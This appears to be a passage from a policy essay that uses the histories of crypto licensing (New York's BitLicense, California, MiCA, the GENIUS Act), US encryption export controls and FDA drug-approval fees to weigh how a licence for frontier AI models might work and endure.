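- An emergency order lapses after 14 days unless a court extends it. No judge reviewed the reasons for Lutnick's letter before he withdrew it.

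## Keeping firms in the scheme: crypto licences

A licensing rule that courts uphold can still fail if the companies it covers leave. Crypto companies can leave more easily than most. An exchange, where customers buy and sell digital currencies, can operate from almost anywhere and block one state's residents by changing its software. New York has still kept a strict crypto licence for more than 11 years.

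### When a company leaves

A company has a reason to stay as long as its local customers bring in more than the licence costs. Suppose compliance costs an exchange $1 million a year and the average customer brings in $20. It would then need 50,000 local customers to break even. New York State has about 6% of the US population, so an exchange with 5 million American customers would have about 300,000 there, worth $6 million a year, and would stay. An exchange with 200,000 American customers would have about 12,000 there, worth $240,000, and would leave. If Vermont imposed the same requirements, even the larger exchange would leave, because its roughly 9,500 customers there would bring in only $190,000.

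This assumes that a company without a licence loses the customers. If it can serve them from abroad without penalty, it has little reason to apply. New York's rule therefore covers business with the state's residents wherever the company is based. Other state laws help too. In 2023 the attorney general used securities law to sue KuCoin, a foreign exchange that had served New Yorkers without registering. KuCoin paid $22 million and agreed to leave the state.

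AI companies can also withhold a product from one market. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal model, which handles images as well as text, in the European Union because the rules there were too unpredictable. Companies would probably withhold models more often from a small country that required its own licence for frontier models than from the United States.

### New York's BitLicense

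The New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS) began looking into virtual currencies in 2013. A few months later Mt. Gox, once the largest bitcoin exchange, collapsed and lost its customers' money. DFS published three versions of its rule between July 2014 and June 2015, according to Davis Polk's *New York's Final "BitLicense" Rule*. The department received more than 4,000 comments, many warning that the rule would stifle new businesses. Greenberg Traurig's *New York State Releases Final BitLicense Regulation* describes the concessions that followed. For example, writing software for virtual currencies does not by itself require a licence, and purely passive investors generally don't need the department's approval.

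The final regulation, the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Virtual Currencies*, took effect on 24 June 2015. The superintendent, who heads the department, decides how much capital each company needs after considering its size, debts and risks, instead of applying a fixed minimum. A licence holder must keep all the coins it owes its customers, maintain a bond or trust account for their benefit, appoint compliance and cybersecurity officers, and admit examiners at least every two years. It also needs written approval before it offers a materially new product.

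Applying costs $5,000, according to the law firm Hunton, and the superintendent must find that the company will operate "in a manner commanding the confidence and trust of the community". That standard is so vague that an applicant has to hire people who know what the department wants. Bitstamp, a European exchange, estimated in 2015 that its application had cost about $100,000 in staff time, legal fees and compliance work.

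When the rule came into force, the law firm Pryor Cashman noted that some in the industry predicted it would drive every virtual currency business out of New York. Kraken, Bitfinex, ShapeShift and several other companies did stop serving New Yorkers that August, but Coinbase, the largest American exchange, applied for a licence and stayed.

The companies that stayed could wait for a licence because DFS let them keep operating. Morgan Lewis' *NYDFS Releases Final Rules for Licensing Virtual Currency Businesses in New York* explains that existing companies had 45 days to apply and then counted as compliant unless DFS refused them. DFS had 90 days to decide, but the superintendent could extend this at will. DFS granted one BitLicense in 2015, one in 2016 and two in 2017. By June 2020 it had approved about 25 companies, or five a year, including some that held trust charters under banking law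 instead of BitLicenses.

Bitstamp got its licence in April 2019, nearly four years after the rule took effect. In the same week DFS refused Bittrex, another exchange, partly because of weak checks on its customers. Bittrex had been serving New Yorkers under the transitional arrangement the whole time. The arrangement kept companies in the scheme, but it also let customers deal for years with an exchange that DFS eventually found unfit. New companies were not covered by it and had to wait for a decision before they could open.

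### The challenge in *Chino*

Theo Chino, who ran a small bitcoin payment business in New York City, sued DFS in October 2015. He blamed the BitLicense for his company's failure, according to *BitLicense Critic Wages One-Man War* (2016), and argued that DFS had no authority to create it. The BitLicense looked vulnerable to a lawsuit because the state legislature had not passed a law on virtual currency and DFS had relied on its general powers over financial services.

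Chino lost in December 2017 in the New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court (*Chino v New York Dept. of Fin. Servs*, 2017). He lost again in April 2019, when the Appellate Division found that any injury was "self-created" because he had submitted an incomplete application and then abandoned it (New York Appellate Division, 2019). He asked the state's highest court to take the case (The Block, *A lawsuit against NYDFS to abolish BitLicense moves to the state's highest court*), but the BitLicense stayed in force.

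A company that had completed its application and waited three years would have been a much stronger plaintiff. But such a company usually still hoped for a licence and was allowed to trade in the meantime, so it had little to gain from suing its regulator. The companies that had left also had little reason to sue, because they were making their money elsewhere.

### The changes of 2020

In June 2020, DFS made it easier for licence holders to offer new coins. Until then, they generally had to ask the department first. Under the new guidance, the department published a list of coins that any licence holder could use, and a company with an approved policy for choosing coins could add others by notifying the department. Many companies therefore no longer needed approval for each coin. In 2023, DFS tightened the guidance and cut the list to eight coins, which it could do without rewriting the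 regulation.

The department also proposed a new kind of conditional licence. The 2015 rule had already allowed conditional licences, to ease the burden on start-ups and small businesses, according to Mondaq's *The NYDFS Finalizes Its BitLicense Proposal*. Under the 2020 version, a newcomer could start sooner by working with a DFS-approved company that could supply some of the systems and compliance staff. This gave approved companies a service to sell to newcomers. The first to use the new licence was PayPal, which had more than 300 million accounts and worked with Paxos, a New York trust company.

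Approved companies had other reasons to keep the BitLicense. They had already paid to get approved, and repeal would have let in competitors that hadn't. They could also show the licence to banks and large investors as evidence that they were respectable. There is little public evidence that they lobbied for the rule, but it was enough for the rule to last that the companies with the most money in New York's crypto market had stopped trying to get rid of it. Coinbase stayed even after January 2023, when it agreed to pay DFS a $50 million fine and spend another $50 million on compliance.

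### California's slower start

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a crypto licensing bill in 2022 but signed a similar one, the Digital Financial Assets Law, in October 2023. A 2024 act postponed the licensing requirement by a year, to 1 July 2026, according to CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile*. The state began taking applications in March 2026, according to *California's Crypto Licensing Era Begins* (2026) by the law firm Baker McKenzie.

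The state office that reviews regulations rejected the first version of these in May for technical reasons and approved a revised one on 29 June, two days before the licensing duty began. On 30 June Newsom signed a bill that repealed the law's chapter on stablecoins, which are tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Morrison Foerster's *California Digital Assets and Fintech Update* (2026) explains that the federal government had begun to regulate stablecoins itself. The bill also exempted many in-game assets and loyalty points, but the rest of the scheme started on time.

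Companies already serving Californians may continue if they submitted a complete application by 1 July. The bill made clear that a placeholder filed to meet the deadline was not enough. Goodwin's *The California DFAL License Application Is Open* (2026) had called the scheme "BitLicensesque", and it does borrow from New York by letting California give a conditional licence to a company that already holds a BitLicense or a comparable New York trust charter. The company must have received its New York approval by a set date, which the bill moved from January 2023 to January 2025 so that more companies qualify. A BitLicense can therefore help its holder get licensed in California too, which gives holders another reason to defend it.

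### Europe's single licence

The European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets regulation (MiCA) made a licence more valuable by letting a company authorised in one member state serve customers in all of them. A licence from a country of 2 million people therefore gives access to a market of about 450 million.

MiCA's licensing rules for exchanges and other service providers took effect on 30 December 2024. Companies already operating lawfully could continue under national rules for up to 18 months while they sought authorisation. Many countries chose a shorter period. Germany's ended in December 2025, according to PayTechLaw's *They are not kidding*. In its *Statement on the end of transitional periods under MiCA* (2026), ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, reminded companies that those in countries with shorter periods had already lost the right to operate without authorisation.

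Regulators did not extend the final deadline of 1 July 2026, although ESMA (2026) had warned a week earlier that some significant companies might miss it. ESMA told companies without authorisation to stop taking new EU customers immediately and wind down their EU business. More than 1,200 companies had once held national registrations, but only 242 had MiCA authorisation on 26 June (Akhtar, 2026, *Europe's MiCA Deadline Leaves Four in Five Crypto Firms Without a Licence*). The consultancy Ecovis estimated in *MiCA Transitional Period Has Ended* that 75–80% of the earlier platforms had left or were leaving.

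That probably overstates how much business Europe lost. A group that once needed several national registrations now needs one authorisation, and some registered companies had few or no customers. The number of customers who had to change provider would be a better measure. But some important companies stayed out. Tether, which issues the world's largest stablecoin, objected to MiCA's requirement that issuers keep much of their reserves in bank deposits and did not seek authorisation. Large exchanges stopped offering its token to Europeans, and the EU kept the requirement.

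Some companies had trouble getting a licence because of where they were based. Greece, Hungary, Poland and Romania had issued no MiCA licences by the deadline, according to Ecovis. Poland had not finished the national law it needed to run the system. A company there could apply in another member state, an option that a Californian company facing a slow regulator would not have.

### The GENIUS Act and its 120-day clock

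Congress had these schemes to learn from when it passed the *Guiding and Establishing National Innovation for U.S. Stablecoins Act* (2025), or GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed on 18 July 2025. In general, only an approved company may issue a payment stablecoin in the United States. The act also restricts what exchanges may offer Americans, so an issuer can't easily avoid the licence by moving abroad. Issuers with less than $10 billion of stablecoins outstanding may choose a state regulator instead of a federal one, but not one with much weaker rules, because a federal committee must certify that the state's rules are substantially similar to the federal ones, according to Paul Hastings' *The GENIUS Act*.

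The regulator has 120 days to decide on a substantially complete application, and the application is deemed approved if it misses the deadline. Congress also made it hard for a regulator to meet the deadline simply by refusing applications. The OCC, which supervises national banks, will license many issuers. It may refuse an application only if the proposed activities would be unsafe or unsound, judged by factors listed in the act (JD Supra's *Regulatory Realignment*). A rejected applicant can ask for a hearing. The regulator must then make a final decision within 60 days of the hearing and give specific findings, according to the statute's text, published by Counsel Stack.

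The regulator still has some control over timing because it decides when an application is substantially complete. Under the OCC's guidance, officials tell the applicant within 30 days whether anything is missing, and must return an incomplete application within another 60 days. An agency under pressure could ask for more documents than it needs. Publishing how many applications it finds incomplete, and why, would make this harder to hide.

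Deemed approval suits stablecoins better than it would suit some AI models. A stablecoin issuer approved without review must still hold reserves and submit to supervision, and the OCC can revoke its approval in certain cases. A regulator might likewise be able to stop a company from selling access to a closed model, but it could not recall an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded. The court extension that *Freedman* suggests would be safer for open-weight models.

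The agencies missed a July 2026 deadline for the detailed rules (The Block, *OCC races to finalize GENIUS Act stablecoin rules by November*, 2026). The OCC issued its main rule on 21 October but left the parts on money laundering and sanctions for later (Newsroom America, *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework*, 2026). The Federal Reserve did not propose its rules until 24 September (Campbell, *Fed proposes stablecoin rules under GENIUS Act*, 2026).

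The licensing duty starts on 18 January 2027, only 89 days after the OCC finished its main rule. Even if a company had applied the day the rule was finished, the 120-day review period could have ended after the duty began. Nobody could apply yet, because the White House budget office had not cleared the forms. The OCC therefore expects to let existing issuers operate without approval while it considers their applications, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Outlines Waiver Process for Stablecoin Issuers Ahead of GENIUS Act Deadline* (2026). It generally expects new issuers to wait for approval.

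| Scheme | Licensing duty began | Terms for existing companies | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BitLicense | June 2015 | Could continue if they applied within 45 days | In force, with conditional licences and pre-approved coins |
| California's law | July 2026 | Can continue if they filed a complete application by 1 July | In force without its stablecoin chapter |
| MiCA, service providers | December 2024 | Could continue for up to 18 months, less in some countries | In force; transition over since 1 July |
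| GENIUS Act | January 2027 | Can seek a waiver if their application is pending | OCC's main rule final; Federal Reserve's proposed in September |

All four schemes treat existing companies more leniently than new ones. This avoids cutting customers off suddenly and gives the biggest potential opponents less reason to fight, but it also gives existing companies a head start.

### Market size or support from incumbents

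A valuable market explains why companies accept a licence better than it explains why governments keep requiring one. India has more than 1.4 billion people, but its permission requirement for AI models lasted two weeks. American banks could hardly leave the country to escape their supervisors, but the regulators still withdrew their crypto non-objection letters soon after the government changed. In both cases, few if any companies held a permission that gave them an advantage over competitors without one.

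That seems to favour support from incumbents as the explanation, but New York's early years don't fit it well. At the end of 2017 only four companies had a BitLicense and many others had complained or left, yet the rule stayed in place. California's law also survived for more than two and a half years before anyone could hold a licence under it, though companies with New York licences could already expect an easier route. Incumbents can also fail to save a rule, as they did in 1978, when Congress deregulated the airlines even though most American airlines opposed it.

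A licensing scheme can survive even when most companies leave it, as Estonia's did. Estonia had approved well over 1,000 crypto companies by 2020, many of which did little business in the country. After a money-laundering scandal at a bank's Estonian branch, the government made the rules much stricter, and by May 2023 only about 100 licensed companies remained. Few stayed for the local market because Estonia has only 1.3 million people. Threatening to leave gives companies influence only if the government wants to keep them, and Estonian officials had wanted most of them gone.

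Politics may explain as much of the BitLicense's survival as either market size or incumbents. The BitLicense is a regulation, so a superintendent who disliked it could have started to repeal it at any time. But New York has had Democratic governors throughout, and none has appointed a superintendent who wanted to repeal it. The bank letters, by contrast, came under officials who opposed them. A better test would be a hostile government taking office in a large market with many licence holders, which has not happened in New York since 2015.

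### Protection for customers or for incumbents

A licence can last because it keeps competitors out, even if it does customers little good. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation for this reason. The Civil Aeronautics Board let in no new major airlines in 40 years. Crypto companies can see the advantage too. Circle had received the first BitLicense, and its largest competitor, Tether, was based abroad. In February 2025 the head of Circle called for all issuers of dollar stablecoins to register in the United States.

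Supporters of the BitLicense can reply that a rule may help incumbents and still protect customers. The rule deserves some credit for protecting them, though less than its defenders claim. When the exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, it had no BitLicense and its American arm did not accept New Yorkers, so the rule probably saved some of them from losses. But the same month Gemini, which DFS supervised, froze withdrawals from a lending programme it ran with another company. At least 29,000 New Yorkers had money in the programme and did not get it back until 2024.

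It is easier to judge whether a licence has become a barrier by how it treats newcomers than by how long it has lasted. DFS could have published how many new applicants gave up, and how long they waited compared with companies that were already operating. A deadline after which pending applications are automatically approved also helps, because incumbents then gain nothing if applications stall. The GENIUS Act has such a deadline, but its waivers let existing issuers operate while new ones wait. If the OCC takes the full 120 days over each application, a new issuer will lose about four months to its established competitors.

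## Loosening in stages: encryption exports and products outside the licence

A licensing scheme can fail even if every company it covers stays in it, because customers may be able to get a similar product from someone it doesn't cover. American officials had this problem in the 1990s with encryption software, which foreign programmers could also write. They loosened the export licence in stages over eight years, and a small part of it is still in force. A licence for frontier AI models would have the same weakness, because it wouldn't cover foreign developers or publishers of open-weight models.

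### Key length and key recovery

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of 0s and 1s, called bits, so each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. An attacker with no better method can try them all. In January 1997, breaking a 40-bit key this way took three and a half hours, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*. At the same speed, a 56-bit key would have taken about 26 years. No computer can try every possible value of a 128-bit key.

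Key recovery means that a third party holds a spare key to encrypted data. A company can use it to read its own files after an employee loses the original key, and the police can use it, with a court order, to read a suspect's messages. The Clinton administration wanted key recovery so that the police would have this access. Under its first plan, the Clipper chip of 1993, two federal agencies would have held the spare keys, but hardly anyone outside the government bought the chip. Later plans let private companies hold the keys. A group of cryptographers warned that any store of spare keys would also give thieves a new way to get the data.

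### From 40 bits to any length

For most of the Cold War, the State Department licensed encryption as a munition. An exporter needed a separate licence for each sale, naming the product and the customer. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) explains that approval could take weeks or months, and that companies selling through dealers often didn't know who the final customer was. The department could refuse a sale even if the customer could buy something just as good elsewhere. Diffie and Landau both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer maker that wanted looser rules, so they were not neutral.

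Software companies won their first big concession in 1992, when the National Security Agency (NSA) agreed to quick approval for mass-market programs that used one of two named algorithms with keys of up to 40 bits. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study that Congress had requested, found no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and described it as probably a political compromise. In the summer of 1995 a French researcher broke a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. The following January a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did it in the same time with one $83,000 machine.

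The limit also weakened encryption inside the United States, where no law restricted it. American technology companies made about half their sales abroad and didn't want to maintain two versions of each product. Netscape did offer two versions of its web browser, a strong one in shops and a 40-bit one online, but most Americans used the weaker one because it was easier to get.

In May 1996 the National Research Council recommended making 56-bit products easy to export and raising the limit periodically as computers improved. The administration instead used permission to export 56-bit products to get companies to develop key recovery. In December it moved control of commercial encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department and let companies export products of any key length that had key recovery. For two years companies could also export 56-bit products without key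 recovery, but only if they promised to develop it in that time. The Commerce Department renewed their permission every six months if they were on schedule.

The bargain collapsed before the two years were up, largely because customers did not want products with a spare key for the police. In September 1998 the administration dropped the condition for 56-bit products. It also allowed exports of much stronger products to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and to banks, health organisations and online merchants in 46 countries. Two months earlier the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had broken a 56-bit key in less than three days with a machine that cost under $250,000, and customers now expected 128-bit keys.

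Vice President Al Gore announced in September 1999 that key length would no longer decide what companies could export. On 14 January 2000, a technical review replaced most licences. The review was a form of deemed approval: if officials did not respond within 30 days, the company could ship to private customers, although officials could pause that period by asking for more information. Companies could also ship "retail" products, which were sold widely and not customised, to foreign governments.

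The European Union then removed controls on encryption trade among its members and with close partners, which put American companies at a disadvantage again. In response, the Bureau of Export Administration (2000), now called BIS, dropped the 30-day wait for exports to 23 countries that October and stopped treating government buyers there differently from private ones.

| Date | Products that became easier to export | Main condition |
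|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits | One of two approved algorithms |
| December 1996 | Any key length with key recovery; 56-bit products without it | For 56-bit products, a promise to develop key recovery within two years |
| December 1998 | 56-bit products; stronger ones for US subsidiaries and selected industries | One-time review |
| January 2000 | Any key length for private buyers; retail products for most governments too | Review, normally up to 30 days, and sales reports |
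| October 2000 | Nearly all products for any buyer in 23 countries | Filing before export, but no wait |
| June 2010 | Most mass-market and other less sensitive products | Registration and a yearly report |
| March 2021 | Many mass-market products and most public source code | None, unless the cryptography is non-standard |

### What a 1% refusal rate means

In the fiscal year that ended in September 1999, just as Gore made his announcement, the government refused almost no encryption exports. The figures for that year come from the Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000), and those for the following year come from its *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001).

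| Outcome | Fiscal 1999 | Share | Fiscal 2000 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 1,517 | 86.7% | 842 | 77.0% |
| Denied | 20 | 1.1% | 9 | 0.8% |
| Returned without action | 212 | 12.1% | 243 | 22.2% |
| Total processed | 1,749 | | 1,094 | |

Officials return an application when, for example, it is incomplete or the product needs no licence. Excluding returned applications raises the 1999 refusal rate only slightly, to 1.3%. The government refused an even smaller share by value, about $13 million of exports against $3.7 billion approved.

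A low refusal rate can mean that the licence is unnecessary. If officials approve nearly every sale, they could let companies sell without asking and avoid the delay. But a low rate can also mean that the licence is deterring the sales it is meant to stop, because companies that expect a refusal don't apply.

The National Research Council heard both accounts a few years earlier. Security officials said they approved nearly all applications, while companies said they had held products back because officials had told them in preliminary talks that the answer would be no. They also disagreed about speed, because officials counted the days or weeks after a formal application and companies counted the months they had spent changing the product to make it acceptable. One company's government contacts had promised it a "rubber-stamp" approval, but it was still waiting after more than a year. Several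 companies would speak only in confidence because they feared criticism would hurt their next application.

The number of review requests after the rule changed suggests that the old licence had deterred some exports. Between 14 January and the end of September 2000, the government processed 680 requests to review products with strong encryption, covering 1,077 items. If the licence had been a formality, most of these products would already have been on sale abroad. Some probably were, and demand was growing quickly anyway, so this evidence is not conclusive.

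An AI licensing agency would have the same trouble interpreting its refusal rate, because developers would talk to it long before they applied. It could keep a record of those talks, including which models a developer changed, delayed or dropped afterwards. Without that record, opponents could cite a 1% refusal rate as proof that the licence was pointless, and supporters as proof that it worked.

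### Why the government gave way

The software industry's favourite argument was that foreigners already sold strong encryption. A 1997 survey by Trusted Information Systems, a security company, found 656 foreign products from 29 countries. Two years later George Washington University counted more than 800, of which at least 167 used strong encryption.

Those counts exaggerated the competition. The National Research Council reviewed foreign product literature and found some badly designed programs, including a British one that accepted a one-character key, though the council doubted that American security programs were better on average. More importantly, most customers wanted encryption inside the word processor or email program they already used. A 1996 government study found no foreign general-purpose software with encryption built in. Export controls therefore slowed the spread of encryption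 among ordinary users, though they could not stop a foreign army from building its own.

The availability of foreign products also doesn't explain when the US loosened its controls. US export law normally required officials to consider whether a product was available abroad, but President Clinton's order of November 1996 exempted encryption from that requirement. He said the relevant facts were too secret to discuss in court. Officials kept strong controls for almost three more years while the number of foreign products grew.

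Electronic commerce is a better explanation because it gave many more people a reason to want strong encryption. Shoppers were starting to send credit card numbers over the internet, and companies were linking their offices through it. In March 1998 more than 100 companies and organisations, including Microsoft and the National Rifle Association, formed a coalition against the controls. The government needed encryption too. Diffie and Landau point out that the military wanted to save money by buying commercial software, which would not be secure enough if export rules discouraged companies from adding strong encryption.

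Estimates of the cost to industry deserve less weight. A think tank put the loss to the US economy at $35 billion to $96 billion by 2002. The National Research Council had earlier tried to estimate just the size of the affected market and could not narrow it to within a factor of 100.

Congress probably determined the timing. By 23 July 1999 five House committees had approved versions of a bill to loosen the controls, and Gore made his announcement eight weeks later. Diffie and Landau think the administration gave way to avoid losing control of the policy to a statute. They also note that Gore needed Silicon Valley's support for his presidential campaign.

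But the bill faced more obstacles than this suggests. Two of the five committees had rewritten it to give the president more power over exports, according to the Congressional Research Service. Its 257 co-sponsors were a clear majority of the House, but 33 short of the 290 votes needed to override a veto if every member voted. The administration may have acted as much to avoid a long fight as to avoid certain defeat.

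The *Bernstein* ruling of May 1999, which treated the encryption rules as a prior restraint, added pressure. But it concerned source code, and most companies sold finished programs, so it probably influenced the new rules' lenient treatment of public source code more than the decision to stop limiting key length.

The controls came to hurt too many people at once, including parts of the government, and the bill in Congress made waiting risky. The change has lasted. A few weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption. Neither the Bush administration nor any other member of Congress joined him, and he dropped the idea.

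### Loosening on purpose

The administration mostly relaxed the controls when it had to, without planning these stages. The National Research Council had recommended relaxing them in deliberate steps and keeping some to "buy time", so that intelligence agencies could adapt and officials could see the effect of each step before taking the next.

A government can loosen controls in stages by customer as well as by product. Banks got strong encryption early because the government had its own reasons for wanting secure payments and because banks are easy to identify. Similarly, in June 2026 Commerce Secretary Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5 before the public could use Fable 5. This approach gets the product to the customers who need it most, but it can also leave those still waiting with fewer powerful allies.

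The key-recovery stage failed because it depended on companies developing something their customers did not want. A condition has a better chance of succeeding if customers value it, or at least don't notice it. An AI developer can usually add monitoring for suspicious use without losing many customers, but would find it harder to sell a model that sends every conversation to the government.

The export rules' other weakness was that they relied on fixed key lengths. Officials were still defending the 40-bit limit after students could break 40-bit keys, and they raised it to 56 bits just after a small non-profit had broken a 56-bit key. A law could set out the stages in advance and specify the evidence that would trigger each one, such as a year of use by approved customers without serious misuse. The agency should also be able to delay a stage if it gives written reasons, because a schedule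 that couldn't change in response to new dangers would be as arbitrary as a fixed key length.

### The part that lasted

Most people now use strong encryption every day, but its exporters still have duties under the old system, though now only for a few kinds of product and buyer. In June 2010 BIS replaced the 30-day review for most products with an online registration and a yearly report in which companies classify their own products. It has since abolished the registration.

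More sensitive products still need a formal classification request. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception ENC* lists these products, which include equipment for large networks, non-public source code, tools for breaking into networks and products customised for governments. A company can usually ship them to close allies as soon as it files, but must wait 30 days before shipping them elsewhere. It must also report its sales twice a year.

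Exporters need an individual licence to sell network equipment to the more sensitive parts of many foreign governments, and to sell code-breaking tools to any government, even an ally's. The exception does not cover embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea.

In March 2021 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed more paperwork. Developers no longer have to email the government when they publish most encryption source code, and makers of many mass-market products no longer have to file a yearly report, according to the bureau's *Export Administration Regulations* (2021). Neither change covers non-standard cryptography, meaning proprietary or unpublished methods. BIS expected 60% fewer yearly reports as a result, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The report is still required for other products, as the bureau's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 742* shows.

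These rules have probably lasted because they place little burden on most companies and are still useful to the NSA, a powerful agency. The Bureau of Industry and Security shares classification requests and reports with an encryption coordinator at Fort Meade, where the NSA has its headquarters. One original purpose of the licence was to learn about commercial products, and the government can do that without blocking a sale. The licences that remain mostly concern foreign governments and national networks, which interest the NSA far more than consumers' web browsers do.

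International agreement also helps keep the controls in place. The United States belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that keep a common list of sensitive exports, including encryption. To drop its controls altogether, the United States would have to either persuade the other members to take encryption off the list or break a commitment.

The rules may instead survive simply because they no longer matter enough for anyone to fight them. Diffie and Landau argued in 2000 that notices about public source code served little purpose, since intelligence agencies could presumably find the code online. BIS took 21 years to abolish most of those notices. Outsiders can't check how much the remaining reports help the NSA, so the rules' survival is not evidence that they improve security.

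### The lead over open-weight models

Open-weight models are the closest AI equivalent of the foreign encryption program. A US licence could keep an American company's model off the market, but a Chinese company could still publish weights that anyone could download.

Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on the market. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) had put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months. The two estimates measure different abilities, so they don't show that the gap halved between October and December.

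A licence can still be useful in that time. Suppose a new closed model can find software flaws that no public model can, and an open-weight model will match it in six and a half months, or about 28 weeks. During a 30-day review, which takes a little over four of those weeks, software companies and operators of important networks could use the model to find and fix flaws. After the review, filters and customer checks required by the licence could hinder attackers for up to 24 more weeks. If the lag were three months, they could do so for only about nine.

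Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what defenders can do in that time. A software company can often write a fix in days, though hospitals and utilities may need months to install it, so even a short delay helps. But in three months nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine against a pathogen that does not exist yet. A licence that delays misuse by only a few months would therefore achieve much less against biological dangers, unless governments used the time to control something else, such as orders for synthetic DNA.

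The published estimates may understate the time available. Raschka compared models already on the market, but a licence applies before release, and a developer may have a working model for months before selling it. The agency could do much of its review while the developer ran its own tests.

A licence could also change the gap. If reviews delayed every leading American model by a month and other developers kept their pace, a three-month lead would shrink to two months. But some developers train their models on the answers of better ones. They would have to wait for the new American models, so their own might also be delayed by a month.

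### Where encryption is a poor guide

Leaks undermined encryption controls less than they would undermine an AI licence. The NSA wanted most of the world's traffic to stay readable, and a few thousand people with strong encryption did not change that. A licence against cyberattacks or biological weapons is meant to stop a small number of dangerous people, any of whom might download an open-weight model. In this respect, the availability of foreign products is a stronger objection to licensing AI than it was to licensing encryption.

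In other ways AI is easier to control than encryption. A few good programmers could build strong encryption from a published description. In 1998 a Swiss company recreated an American program, Pretty Good Privacy, from source code printed in a book that was legal to export. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of chips, so governments have far fewer developers to watch and can also restrict the hardware. Once a developer publishes the weights, though, others can run the model with far less equipment than it took to train.

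Encryption also reached a point where more strength hardly mattered. Once a foreign company sold a sound 128-bit product, customers gained little from an American one with longer keys, so the controls permanently lost much of their purpose. AI models, by contrast, keep improving. By the time an open-weight model matches today's best closed model, a newer closed model will probably be ahead of it and may have dangerous abilities that nobody can download yet. A licence could therefore remain useful for new models even after it becomes useless for old ones.

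This is a reason to let the conditions on each model expire separately. The AI Diffusion Rule would have lifted them automatically for model weights by exempting closed models weaker than the best open one. A more careful version would have the agency test the closed and open models for the ability that had justified the conditions, because a model with a better average score is not necessarily better at hacking. The agency might also keep a condition if the open model was much harder or more expensive to use. It should have to publish its reasons, and the law should not let officials set the comparison aside by calling it secret, as President Clinton did for encryption in 1996.

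The comparison matters even more for American open-weight models, because their developers cannot add conditions or withdraw a model after release. Raschka estimates that the best American open-weight model is about three months behind its Chinese competitor. Blocking the release of such a model would do little to stop an attacker who could already download the Chinese one, but it would give American researchers and start-ups another reason to build on Chinese models.

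## Securing money and defenders: drugs, aircraft and nuclear power

Drug approval, aircraft certification and nuclear licensing can each keep a company's main product off the market for years, while most companies can ignore what is left of the encryption rules. The three approval systems have lasted for decades anyway. Companies in these industries complain about delays, but they seldom ask Congress to abolish the approval requirement, and some lobby to keep the agency well funded.

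### Drug approval before the fees

The 1938 law gave the FDA only 60 days to object to a new drug, and the agency received more than 6,000 applications in the first nine years, according to *Part III* of its official history. Clarke's *50 Years* recounts that companies also routinely sent doctors new drugs to try on patients.

Thalidomide nearly got through this system. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer, found the safety data incomplete, and each time she told the company so, the 60 days started again. She still had not approved the drug in 1961, when reports from Europe linked it to birth defects.

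Senator Estes Kefauver had been demanding a stricter drug law for two years, but few people had listened. Congress passed one in October 1962. It ended deemed approval, required proof from well-controlled trials that a drug worked, and made the agency assess the effectiveness of every drug introduced since 1938.

By the 1980s the FDA could not keep up with drug applications. In *PDUFA Lays the Foundation*, Woodcock and Junod describe a review process that nobody really managed. Reviewers could set an application aside for long periods while waiting for colleagues. Companies sent in unfinished applications, with blank pages for results still to come, because they knew nobody would read them soon. AIDS activists protested the delays outside the agency's headquarters, carrying tombstones.

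### The bargain of 1992

For decades, both the FDA and the companies it regulated had resisted the idea of charging for reviews. In a 1983 study, FDA officials worried that fees would make the agency dependent on the companies, which could then be expected to "exert more influence". When the agency proposed fees anyway in 1985, companies called them a "tax on innovation".

Gerald Mossinghoff, the head of the drug makers' association, broke the deadlock. He had come from the Patent Office, which was funded by fees. His members would pay fees on four conditions: the fees had to add to Congress's money instead of replacing it, go only to drug reviews, be reasonable, and come with a long-term commitment to improve the process. Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) in October 1992. In return for the fees, the FDA agreed to clear its backlog and aim to approve or refuse the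 most important drugs within six months and others within 12.

Companies agreed to the fees largely because delays in approval cost them more. In the 2026 fiscal year, the fee for a full application was about $4.7 million. A drug that will sell for $500 million a year brings in almost $42 million a month, so a company gains from the fee if it speeds up approval by a few days. The 1992 law also split the charges about equally among applications, products already on sale and factories, so the agency's income did not collapse in a year with few applications.

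In *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers (2024) calculated how long the FDA took to approve new drugs. The table gives the median time in months for each period between fee renewals.

| Approved | All new drugs | Standard review | Priority review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 to 1992, before the fees | 26.6 | 33.5 | 21.6 |
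| 1992 to 1997 | 18.5 | 22.9 | 12.1 |
| 1997 to 2002 | 12.2 | 16.2 | 6.4 |
| 2002 to 2007 | 10.0 | 17.8 | 6.0 |
| 2007 to 2012 | 10.0 | 13.0 | 7.1 |
| 2012 to 2017 | 10.6 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| 2017 to 2022 | 8.1 | 12.0 | 8.0 |

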